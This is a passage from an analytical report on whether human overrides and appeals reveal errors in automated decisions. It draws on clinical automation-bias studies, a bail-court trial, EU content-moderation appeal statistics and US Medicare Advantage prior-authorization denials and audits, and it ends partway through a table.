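About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the highlights fell on irrelevant features such as body fat or low bone density, which should have been a warning. Even with these explanations, clinicians using the biased models were 9.1 points less accurate than without a model. The improvement of 2.3 points over the biased model alone was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This gives some reason to doubt that the Allegheny workers would have found the false zeros if the tool had displayed its inputs, although a zero is easier to interpret when the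 worker remembers a record than a highlighted patch on an X-ray is.

The accuracy figures can't be converted into a detection rate because clinicians estimated three likelihoods for each patient instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A biased model could also be wrong about one diagnosis and right about the other two.

Each clinician saw only three cases with a biased model, and someone who used it every day might notice the pattern. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. In two experiments, an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians treated the patients one at a time and had trouble learning from the results that all of them were equally sensitive.

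### Language-model advice with deliberate errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The protocol called for errors that were subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

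Physicians given error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those given a mix of flawed and sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it was right in about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice. Using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead gives 54 percent.

These percentages serve as a rough detection rate, and the control group's 9.5 percent of wrong diagnoses as a rough false override rate. The detection rate is probably too high, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who reached the right diagnosis without opening the advice had not caught an error in it.

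If physicians override 62 percent of the model's errors and 9.5 percent of its good advice, 1,000 cases with 50 errors would produce about 121 overrides. Of these, 31 would mark real errors and 90 would reject good advice, while 19 errors would pass unnoticed. Doubling the errors would raise the override rate from 12.1 to 14.7 percent, which a hospital could detect over a few thousand cases. A hospital could therefore learn much more about the model from the physicians' overrides than from the radiologists'.

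A 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's. If the cues worked by helping physicians reject bad advice, adding them to a live system would change the override rate even if the model stayed the same.

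*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, recorded a simple choice to accept or reject AI recommendations, unlike the two trials above. Participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and co-authors, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, whether it was correct or incorrect.

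### What people would have decided without the advice

Someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have made the same mistake without it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe each response by the decision the person would have made with no recommendation and whether the person complies when the recommendation differs. A log that records only the final decision cannot distinguish a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone from one who abandoned a correct diagnosis.

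*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors saw an AI assistant's diagnosis with consultations in which the assistant produced one but doctors couldn't see it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) if they saw its diagnosis and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) if they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement would have occurred anyway, because the cases were hard and misled both the doctors and the software.

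Experience seems to reduce mainly the errors that the AI's advice causes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI, so the false marks apparently did not cause their suspicion in the other 11.

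*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) used a real model's own errors and recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw its output. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians then switched to the model's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. The clinician's final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104 rejections, so only those 33 were certain to be model errors. In the other 71, the clinician's final diagnosis was wrong and the model may have been right.

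Clinicians also accepted 16 wrong answers. In these disagreements, they therefore caught between 67 percent of the model's errors (33 of 49) and 87 percent (104 of 120, if the model was also wrong in the other 71 rejections). This is higher than in most of the planted-error studies, but it excludes every case in which the model's error matched the clinician's own first guess. Senior staff were more often right when they rejected the model's answer. Professors of otology were right in 11 of 26 rejections and senior residents in 14 of 30, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents.

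### When the model marks nothing

When an AI misses something, the user has no suggestion to reject. In a *Radiology* study from July 2026, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI sometimes failed to mark a cancer. In those cases, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less often and for less time.

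Counting dismissed alerts would miss all of these cancers, but software could catch some of them by comparing the model's marks with the radiologist's final report and recording every finding the radiologist added. At a sensitivity of 39 percent, this would reveal about two in five of the cancers the model missed.

### A randomised trial in a bail court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from a randomised trial in a working court, with no planted errors. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a points-based tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

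The judge's decisions went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened without it. A live log would have recorded all of the agreement as acceptance.

The selective labels problem makes it impossible to calculate a detection rate here too, but randomisation can still show whether the tool changed the number of mistakes. Suppose two groups of 1,000 arrestees differ only in whether the judge saw the tool. About the same number in each group would offend if released without a deposit, so that number, though unknown, cancels out when the groups are compared. If the judge sets cash bail for 20 more people in the group with the tool, and 5 fewer of those released are rearrested, then 5 of the 20 extra bail decisions were needed and 15 were not.

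Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Always following the tool would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The algorithm in the mid-Atlantic bail court did better than most judges, but that comparison held release rates equal. The Dane County analysis used the tool's recommendations without adjustment and counted excessive harshness against it. Under this method, a judge who overrides a harsh tool can look skilled even if she ranks defendants no better than the tool does.

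### From the laboratory to a live log

The planted errors made up 30 percent of the suggestions in the main mammography test and half of the cases in the language-model trials, far more than most organisations would tolerate in a deployed model. Frequent errors give people a reason to become suspicious, so people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study had the opposite effect because they built trust, but a deployed system may have months to build it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the readers used a simulated product.

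Users' expectations also affect how many errors they catch. In a non-clinical classification task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* told some participants that the AI was 20 percent wrong, told others the equivalent, that it was 80 percent correct, and told a third group nothing. On the samples that the AI got wrong, participants' error rates were 13 percent in the first group, 20 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third.

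Participants may be more careful than they would be on a night shift because they know they are being studied, or less careful because their mistakes can't harm a patient or get them sued. The studies don't show which effect is larger. With written cases, participants also can't ask the patient another question or open an older record, which is how staff could discover a false input in real work.

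Even so, most of the experiments make override logs look somewhat more informative than the field studies do, as measured by the gap between the detection rate and the false override rate. This gap was at least 28 percentage points for the very experienced radiologists and perhaps 45 to 50 for the physicians advised by ChatGPT, compared with roughly 10 for the mandatory labels in Allegheny and zero for the Boston kidney alerts. The main exception was the inexperienced radiologists, whose gap was near zero. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, also found that people agreed less often with incorrect recommendations than with correct ones.

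Part of this advantage probably comes from the laboratory setting, where people see a few suggestions one at a time and have time to read them. A hospital could measure how much of the advantage remains in daily work by slipping old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong suggestions into the normal queue, then counting how many of those suggestions staff reject. A missed error would harm no one because these patients' care is already over, but the extra cases would take up staff time.

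## Appeals against content moderation decisions

Social media platforms remove so many posts and suspend so many accounts that nobody can check every decision, and nobody plants known errors among the decisions. But the people affected file tens of millions of appeals a year, and European law requires the platforms to count those appeals and publish the results.

Both software and human moderators make these decisions. Social Media Today reported that TikTok made 94.1 percent of its EU removals without human review in the first half of 2026. The extent of automation is less clear on other platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but labelled no individual decisions as fully automated. The appeal figures therefore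 cover human mistakes as well as model errors.

### Two layers of appeal

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must tell the user why and explain how to challenge the decision. The first layer of appeal is the platform's internal complaint system, in which the company reviews its own decision for free. The Act calls these appeals "complaints".

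The second layer is an out-of-court dispute body, certified by a national regulator. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, puts the number of these bodies at nine. Staff of one of them, the Berlin-based User Rights, co-wrote the article. The platform pays for the procedure, and users usually pay nothing. Platforms must engage with a body's decision in good faith but don't have to carry it out. Both layers are also open to people who reported a post that the platform then left up.

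Platforms must publish regular reports on how many internal appeals they received and what they decided. They must also report the number of out-of-court disputes, the outcomes, the median time taken and the share of decisions they implemented. For automated moderation, they must include "indicators of accuracy". They also send a statement of reasons for each restriction to a public database. The dispute bodies report the number of disputes, their outcomes and how long they took to the regulators that certified them every year. Five of these bodies have published transparency reports.

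### What the platforms report

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled appeal counts from the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first period for which every platform had to use the same template. The table combines these with Trujillo and colleagues' counts of actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its own rules. Such actions make up nearly all moderation. The last two columns are approximate because they divide figures from one source by figures from the other.

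| Platform | Appeals decided | Reversal rate | Moderation actions | Appeals per 100 actions | Reversals per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 258.7 million | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% | 55.9 million | 15.5 | 6.2 |
| YouTube, including ads | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 78.2 million | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% | 171.8 million | 3.9 | 1.2 |
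| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% | 19.8 million | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Across the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, including shops, the reversal rate was 39.1 percent. Google Search received another 17.8 million appeals but published no outcomes. If it had rejected them all, the overall rate would have been 28 percent.

In the table, TikTok had the highest reversal rate of the five platforms, but Instagram reversed more than twice as many decisions per 100 actions. This is a reason to doubt Maynard's description of the reversal rate as the closest thing the Act provides to "a self-graded error rate". Neither figure is an error rate, because most decisions went unappealed. As with any appeals, the possible range of error rates is almost as wide as the unappealed share.

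### Why the platforms cannot be compared

The common template standardised the columns in these reports but not what the platforms count. Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions in each platform's report with the statements of reasons it had sent to the public database. The two totals should roughly agree, and they did for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions taken on its own initiative but sent only 0.69 million matching statements. For actions that followed users' notices, its database entries outnumbered those in its report by hundreds to one. Snapchat's appeal rate across both kinds of action is about 0.7 percent using the report's figures and about 5 percent using the database's.

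Platforms also make different kinds of decisions. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of the appeals it decided, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3 percent. A seller whose listing is removed because a safety certificate is missing can send the certificate and get the listing back, even though the original decision may have been right given the information available at the time. Someone whose post is removed for breaking a rule against threats has no comparable document to send.

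How easily users can appeal can also affect how many decisions are reversed. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. Under commitments that the Commission later made legally binding, Meta will add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. If users can explain, for example, that the "weapon" in a photograph is a theatre prop, reviewers may reverse more decisions even though the classifier makes the same mistakes.

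The Act also allows platforms to suspend users who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions that Maynard counted. YouTube's low reversal rate may be partly due to an unusual number of baseless appeals, or YouTube may judge appeals more strictly than other platforms do, and the published figures fit both explanations.

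### Reviewed cases and default decisions

Reviewers at the out-of-court bodies don't work for the platform, unlike those who decide internal appeals. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal appeals that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform.

In many of the cases behind that percentage, nobody examined the content, so it doesn't show that platforms lose nearly every time an outsider reviews their decisions. Dispute bodies can rule for the user by default if a platform fails to send the post in question. These rulings show that the platform didn't cooperate, but not whether its original decision was wrong.

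Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* counts decisions overturned after review separately from those issued by default. The centre is a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, and decided 10,285. After reviewing the content, it upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714. In the other 7,378 cases, or 72 percent, it received no content and issued a default decision for the user.

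The reversal rate is 88 percent if defaults count as reversals, but it was 59 percent among the 2,907 cases that the centre reviewed. This difference varies greatly by type of dispute. In the table, the number of decisions about accounts is the total minus the other two types, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions | Reviewed | Overturned, reviewed cases only | Overturned, defaults included |
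|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | about 3,200 | about 2,160 | 63% | about 75% |
| Content the platform removed | about 1,800 | about 590 | 52% | about 84% |
| Suspended accounts | about 5,200 | about 130 | 35% | about 98% |
| All | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% | 88% |

Account suspensions look like the platforms' worst decisions when the defaults are included, but their best when only reviewed cases are counted. However, the 35 percent figure comes from only about 130 cases, and those depended on what the platforms sent. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes. Platforms sometimes told the centre they could not find the post, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile.

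Excluding the defaults therefore makes the figure more meaningful, but not representative. A platform that supplied content only when it expected to win would lower its reversal rate among reviewed cases. The centre does not say whether any platform did this, but platforms do control which removals it can examine. They have less control over posts they left up, because the centre can view those through the user's link. This is one reason such posts make up about three quarters of the reviewed cases, so the overall 59 percent mostly reflects complaints about content that stayed online.

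Defaults inflate other published rates too. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* repeated the centre's earlier claim that more than three quarters of its decisions had overturned the platform's decision, but that figure included defaults. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. It decided 66 percent of disputes over restricted content that it needed the platform to supply on the basis of missing information.

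A ruling against a platform may also change nothing for the user. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ultimately handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13 percent. An engineer who counted restored posts to find the dispute body's reversals would therefore miss most reversals of Meta's decisions.

### High reversal rates and high accuracy

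TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions to act against content in the second half of 2025 were correct, a measure known as precision. Over the same period, it reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions that users appealed.

A platform can have high precision and still reverse a large share of appealed removals, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 24,000 of the removals are wrong, so its precision is 97.6 percent. Users appeal half of the wrongful removals and 14,000 of the 976,000 correct ones. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 12,000 of the 26,000 appealed decisions, or 46 percent. The other 12,000 wrongful removals stay in place because no one appealed them.

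TikTok's precision of 97.6 percent would imply about 6.2 million mistakes among its 258.7 million moderation actions, but it reversed more decisions than that on appeal, about 7.1 million. This may be partly because the appeals covered human decisions, older decisions or account suspensions that the precision figure left out. Reviewers may also have restored some posts that did break the rules. The gap is wider for Instagram, which reported a precision of 97 percent, or about 3 mistakes per 100 actions, but reversed about 6 of every 100.

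Reported precision also depends on how a company decides that a removal was correct. If TikTok had counted every decision it did not reverse on appeal as correct, its totals would have given a precision of about 97.2 percent, close to the one it reported. This doesn't show that TikTok used that method, but under it, any removal the user didn't appeal would count as correct, even if it was a mistake.

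Accuracy, unlike precision, is the share of all judgements that were right, including decisions to leave content alone. TikTok's accuracy for the period was 91.8 percent. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught, was 93.8 percent. If the precision, accuracy and recall figures describe the same set of posts, about 964 of every 1,000 posts in it broke the rules. The system caught 904 of those and missed 60. It wrongly acted against 22 of the other 36 and rightly left 14 alone.

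Such a set is very different from TikTok as a whole. Worldwide, the company removed only about 0.7 percent of uploads in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The set probably consisted mostly of posts that the system had already flagged. If so, the recall figure leaves out rule-breaking posts that the system missed.

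Trujillo and colleagues list YouTube's figures for user content as 98.9 percent accuracy and 0.15 percent recall. On a site where about 1 percent of content breaks the rules, a system that leaves almost everything up will be right about 99 percent of the time while missing almost every violation.

The definitions may also have changed over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), which summarizes its report for the first half of that year, gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2 percent. The rate then fell to 91.8 percent with the new reporting template, so the drop may reflect a different calculation and is weak evidence that moderation got worse.

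Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's worldwide enforcement precision for the first time, at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reported the error rate as fewer than one wrongful removal for every 1,000 pieces of content produced. That rate looks much lower because it is a share of all content, nearly all of which is harmless and stays up.

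If one in ten of Facebook's moderation actions in Europe was also wrong, the 1.2 reversals per 100 actions corrected only about one mistake in eight. This estimate is crude because it applies a worldwide figure for removals to all kinds of European moderation and assumes that every reversal was justified. But it suggests that an appeal system can reverse 30 percent of appealed decisions and still leave most errors uncorrected.

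### Meta's nudity removals in late 2024

A change in the number of successful appeals can be informative even when nobody knows how many removals are wrong. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute gives an example in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, published by the DSA Observatory, a research project on the Digital Services Act. The example uses Meta's own figures for enforcement against adult nudity and sexual activity. In late 2024, the number of actions roughly doubled from the previous quarter to 66.6 million.

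Users might have posted far more pornography, Meta might have got better at finding it, or Meta might have begun removing more posts that were allowed. Davy reasoned that in the last case more users would appeal, but found that the number of appeals had stayed level while the number of successful appeals had more than doubled.

Invented appeal counts show how much the total concealed. The numbers of actions are close to Meta's.

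| | Quarter before | Quarter of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 33 million | 66 million |
| Appeals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Successful appeals | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 actions | 30 | 15 |
| Reversal rate | 20% | 45% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 actions | 6.1 | 6.8 |

The third row suggests that enforcement got worse. An analyst who watched only the first two rows might conclude that it had improved, because people had become half as likely to appeal. Davy concluded that at least some of the extra enforcement had affected content that Meta should have left alone.

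This conclusion about the number of wrongful removals doesn't imply that a larger share of removals was wrong. Successful appeals more than doubled, but enforcement roughly doubled too, so successful appeals per action may have risen only slightly. If a constant 10 percent of removals are mistakes, doubling the removals doubles the mistakes. The reversal rate rose steeply largely because unsuccessful appeals fell, from 800,000 to 550,000 in the invented figures. Many of the additional removals may have hit spam accounts whose owners never appeal, although that alone would not explain why unsuccessful appeals fell.

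Meta's reviewers could also have become more lenient that quarter, since three months is long enough for Meta to rewrite their instructions. Davy's figures are most useful as a reason to investigate. Checking a random sample of a few hundred removals from each quarter would show whether precision had fallen. Davy complained that Meta published no precision figures. Meta has since released worldwide figures, but they cover each platform as a whole, so they don't show the precision for any one policy.

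TikTok (2025) reported a different pattern for the first half of 2025. Appeals rose where enforcement rose, but their success rates stayed broadly stable. This would be expected if the company had enforced its rules more often with about the same accuracy, provided that its users and reviewers behaved as before.

Quarterly figures can hide brief faults. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If wrongful removals doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter, their quarterly total would rise by only about 8 percent. Daily counts of successful appeals would show such a fault much more clearly once reviewers had decided the first appeals.

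### Appeals by people who reported content

The DSA lets people appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so its appeal system can in principle reveal favourable errors, which most appeal systems miss.

On some platforms, few people appeal decisions about content they reported. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr for the first half of 2025, lists 161 appeals from people who had reported content. Tumblr classed 159 as invalid and rejected the other two. With only two valid appeals, the lack of reversals is not evidence that Tumblr rarely left harmful posts up.

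People have less reason to appeal a decision about someone else's post than one about their own. A successful appeal may do nothing for them except remove something they have already seen. They must also have reported the post first, which used to take 11 to 20 clicks for illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has committed to making the reporting tool accessible within two clicks.

Appeals Centre Europe has a very different caseload. In about 39 percent of its eligible disputes, nearly 5,000, complainants asked a platform to take content down. That is more than twice the share in which users asked for their own content to be restored. Many of the takedown disputes came from organisations that search systematically for such posts. Three groups that monitor hate speech filed more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 disputes the centre reviewed about content left up, and it ruled against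 the platform in 68 percent of these groups' cases.

One of these groups, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84 percent of its reviewed cases. Most concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. These cases are useful evidence of a weakness because engineers can test for it in a specific language and type of content. But digiQ chose which posts to dispute, presumably favouring clear violations, so the 84 percent is not the share of reported Slovak posts that platforms wrongly left up.

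Overturn rates also vary by type of rule. The centre overturned 70 percent of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech but only 31 percent of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. Platforms may handle misinformation better, or the people who report it may more often object to claims that the rules allow.

To estimate how much harmful content remains on a platform, a company has to sample posts without waiting for reports. Meta does this to estimate prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. These estimates also depend on human judgement. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

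## Appeals against health insurance denials

American health insurers also report how many of their denials people appeal and how often the appeals succeed. These figures are unusually useful because federal auditors once checked a random sample of denials, so the reversal rate can be compared with an error rate.

### Prior authorization and the appeal route

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor or hospital sends a request with medical records, and the insurer approves it, denies it or approves part of it, for example 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

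The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to cover people who qualify for Medicare, most of them aged 65 or over. Because the payment is fixed, an insurer can make more money by denying care.

After a denial, the patient can go without the treatment, pay for it herself, or appeal. Her doctor can also appeal for her. The insurer first reconsiders its decision. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

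The statistics cover all denials and do not show which ones a model influenced. A denial may have come from a clinician who read the file, a clerk who overlooked a document, or software that applied a fixed rule or a prediction.

### Limits on the share of wrong denials

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, analyses the counts that insurers must send to the government. In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent) wholly or partly. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, or about 470,000, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded wholly or partly.

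If the reviewers were always right, between 9.3 and 97.8 percent of the denials were wrong. The lower limit counts only the denials overturned on appeal (80.7 percent of the 11.5 percent that were appealed), and the upper limit also counts the 88.5 percent that nobody appealed. The upper limit drops to 80.7 percent if people are at least as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one.

Some insurers' figures are even less informative. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials, and Kaiser reversed 51 percent of those, the lowest reversal rate of any large insurer. Because so few denials were appealed, the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8 to 99.2 percent. Kaiser's low reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that it denied care more accurately than Centene, which reversed 95.5 percent of its appealed denials.

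### Why the 2025 figures are lower

A federal rule now requires many insurers to publish their prior authorization figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the first figures, which cover 2025. Insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43 percent in the Marketplace plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act.

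The 67 percent for 2025 is not directly comparable with the 80.7 percent for 2024. For 2024, KFF pooled all the appeals, so insurers with more appeals had more influence on the result. For 2025, most insurers published only percentages, and KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its enrolment.

Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One decides 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 percent, and the other decides 1,000 and reverses 40 percent. Pooling the appeals gives a reversal rate of 85 percent, but weighting each insurer's rate by enrolment gives 65 percent. Kaiser, with few appeals and a 2025 reversal rate of 40 percent, lowers the weighted average much more than it would lower a pooled one.

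The 2025 figures also leave out urgent requests and cover only the largest insurers, which have 69 percent of Medicare Advantage members. They are supposed to combine all levels of appeal, whereas the 2024 figures cover only the insurer's own reconsideration. Independent reviewers see only denials that the insurer has already upheld, so including their decisions could lower the 2025 rate. Because of these differences, the drop from 80.7 to 67 percent is weak evidence that insurers changed their behaviour.

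No one can calculate limits on the error rate from the 2025 percentages either, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### An audit of randomly chosen denials

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) is an independent audit of denials by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department. Fifteen of the largest insurers, covering nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members, listed every denial they issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. The auditors randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials from these lists and found 247 eligible for the audit. To limit the paperwork, they sampled insurers with many denials less heavily, then weighted the results to correct for this.

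Medical billing specialists compared each request with the coverage rules, and a doctor judged whether the treatment was medically necessary when the case depended on it. An estimated 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent).

According to KFF, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the denials appealed. That reversal rate was about six times the audited error rate. Based on appeals alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from about 6 to 99 percent, depending on how many unappealed denials were wrong. The audited rate is near the bottom of that range.

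The audit also found that insurers reversed about one in five wrong denials within three months, which amounts to 2.8 percent of all denials. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, so most of the wrong denials that remained in place did so because nobody had appealed them.

Together, the two sources show roughly what happened to every 1,000 denials in 2019. The table counts every reversal in the audit as the result of an appeal, and most of them were.

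| | Denials | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request met the coverage rules | 133 | about 28 | about 28 |
| Request did not meet the rules | 867 | about 47 | about 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 75 | about 60 |

On these figures, people appealed about 21 percent of the wrong denials and 5 percent of the right ones. This is a step towards what Shavell called separation, in which only people who have suffered an error appeal, but people did not appeal most of the wrong denials.

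The table also suggests that about half of the reversed denials were for requests that the auditors would not have approved. The lower limit on the error rate counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, so it may include some correct denials. It is still too low, because it leaves out about 105 wrong denials that nobody appealed.

These estimates are uncertain because the appeal figures cover all insurers for a year, while the audit covers 15 insurers for a week. The confidence interval for denials that were wrong and reversed runs from 14 to 57 per 1,000, so the share of the 60 reversals that corrected errors could range from less than a quarter to nearly all.

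### What the auditors counted as an error

Many of the wrong denials came from insurers applying their own clinical criteria. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an X-ray, although Medicare's rule for CT scans has no such requirement. The HHS OIG auditors could not determine whether the government would have allowed some of these denials, because its guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague. Software that applied the X-ray requirement perfectly would still have produced denials that the audit counted as wrong.

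The review process may have made the estimate too low. One doctor could decide that a treatment was unnecessary, but three had to agree that it was necessary before a denial counted as wrong. The auditors also relied on records that the insurers supplied.

A later rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria from 2024. Insurers may have dropped some of their stricter requirements, so the 13.3 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of today's error rate.

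America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the insurers' trade association, objected to the impression the audit gave and said insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). If insurers denied the other 5 percent and 13 percent of those denials were wrong, they wrongly denied about 0.7 percent of all requests, but the chance that a given denial was wrong was still 13 percent.

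The same audit sampled denials of payment for care that patients had already received. An estimated 18.1 percent of these were wrong, mostly because of staff mistakes or incorrectly programmed claims software. Insurers had reversed about a third of the wrong payment denials within three months, compared with a fifth of the wrong prior authorization denials, although both estimates are imprecise.

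In one of the payment cases, the software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and treated it as outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the auditors asked for the file, and told them that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. In another case, a provider sent a screenshot showing that the insurer had already authorized a cancer patient's radiation therapy. That single objection led the insurer to reverse the denial and correct the software.

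### Denials of skilled nursing care

Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to these facilities, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

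A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care after a hospital stay. The table combines the reversal rates from the two reports with the denial and appeal rates from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

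| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 100 denials | Reversals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 | 2 |
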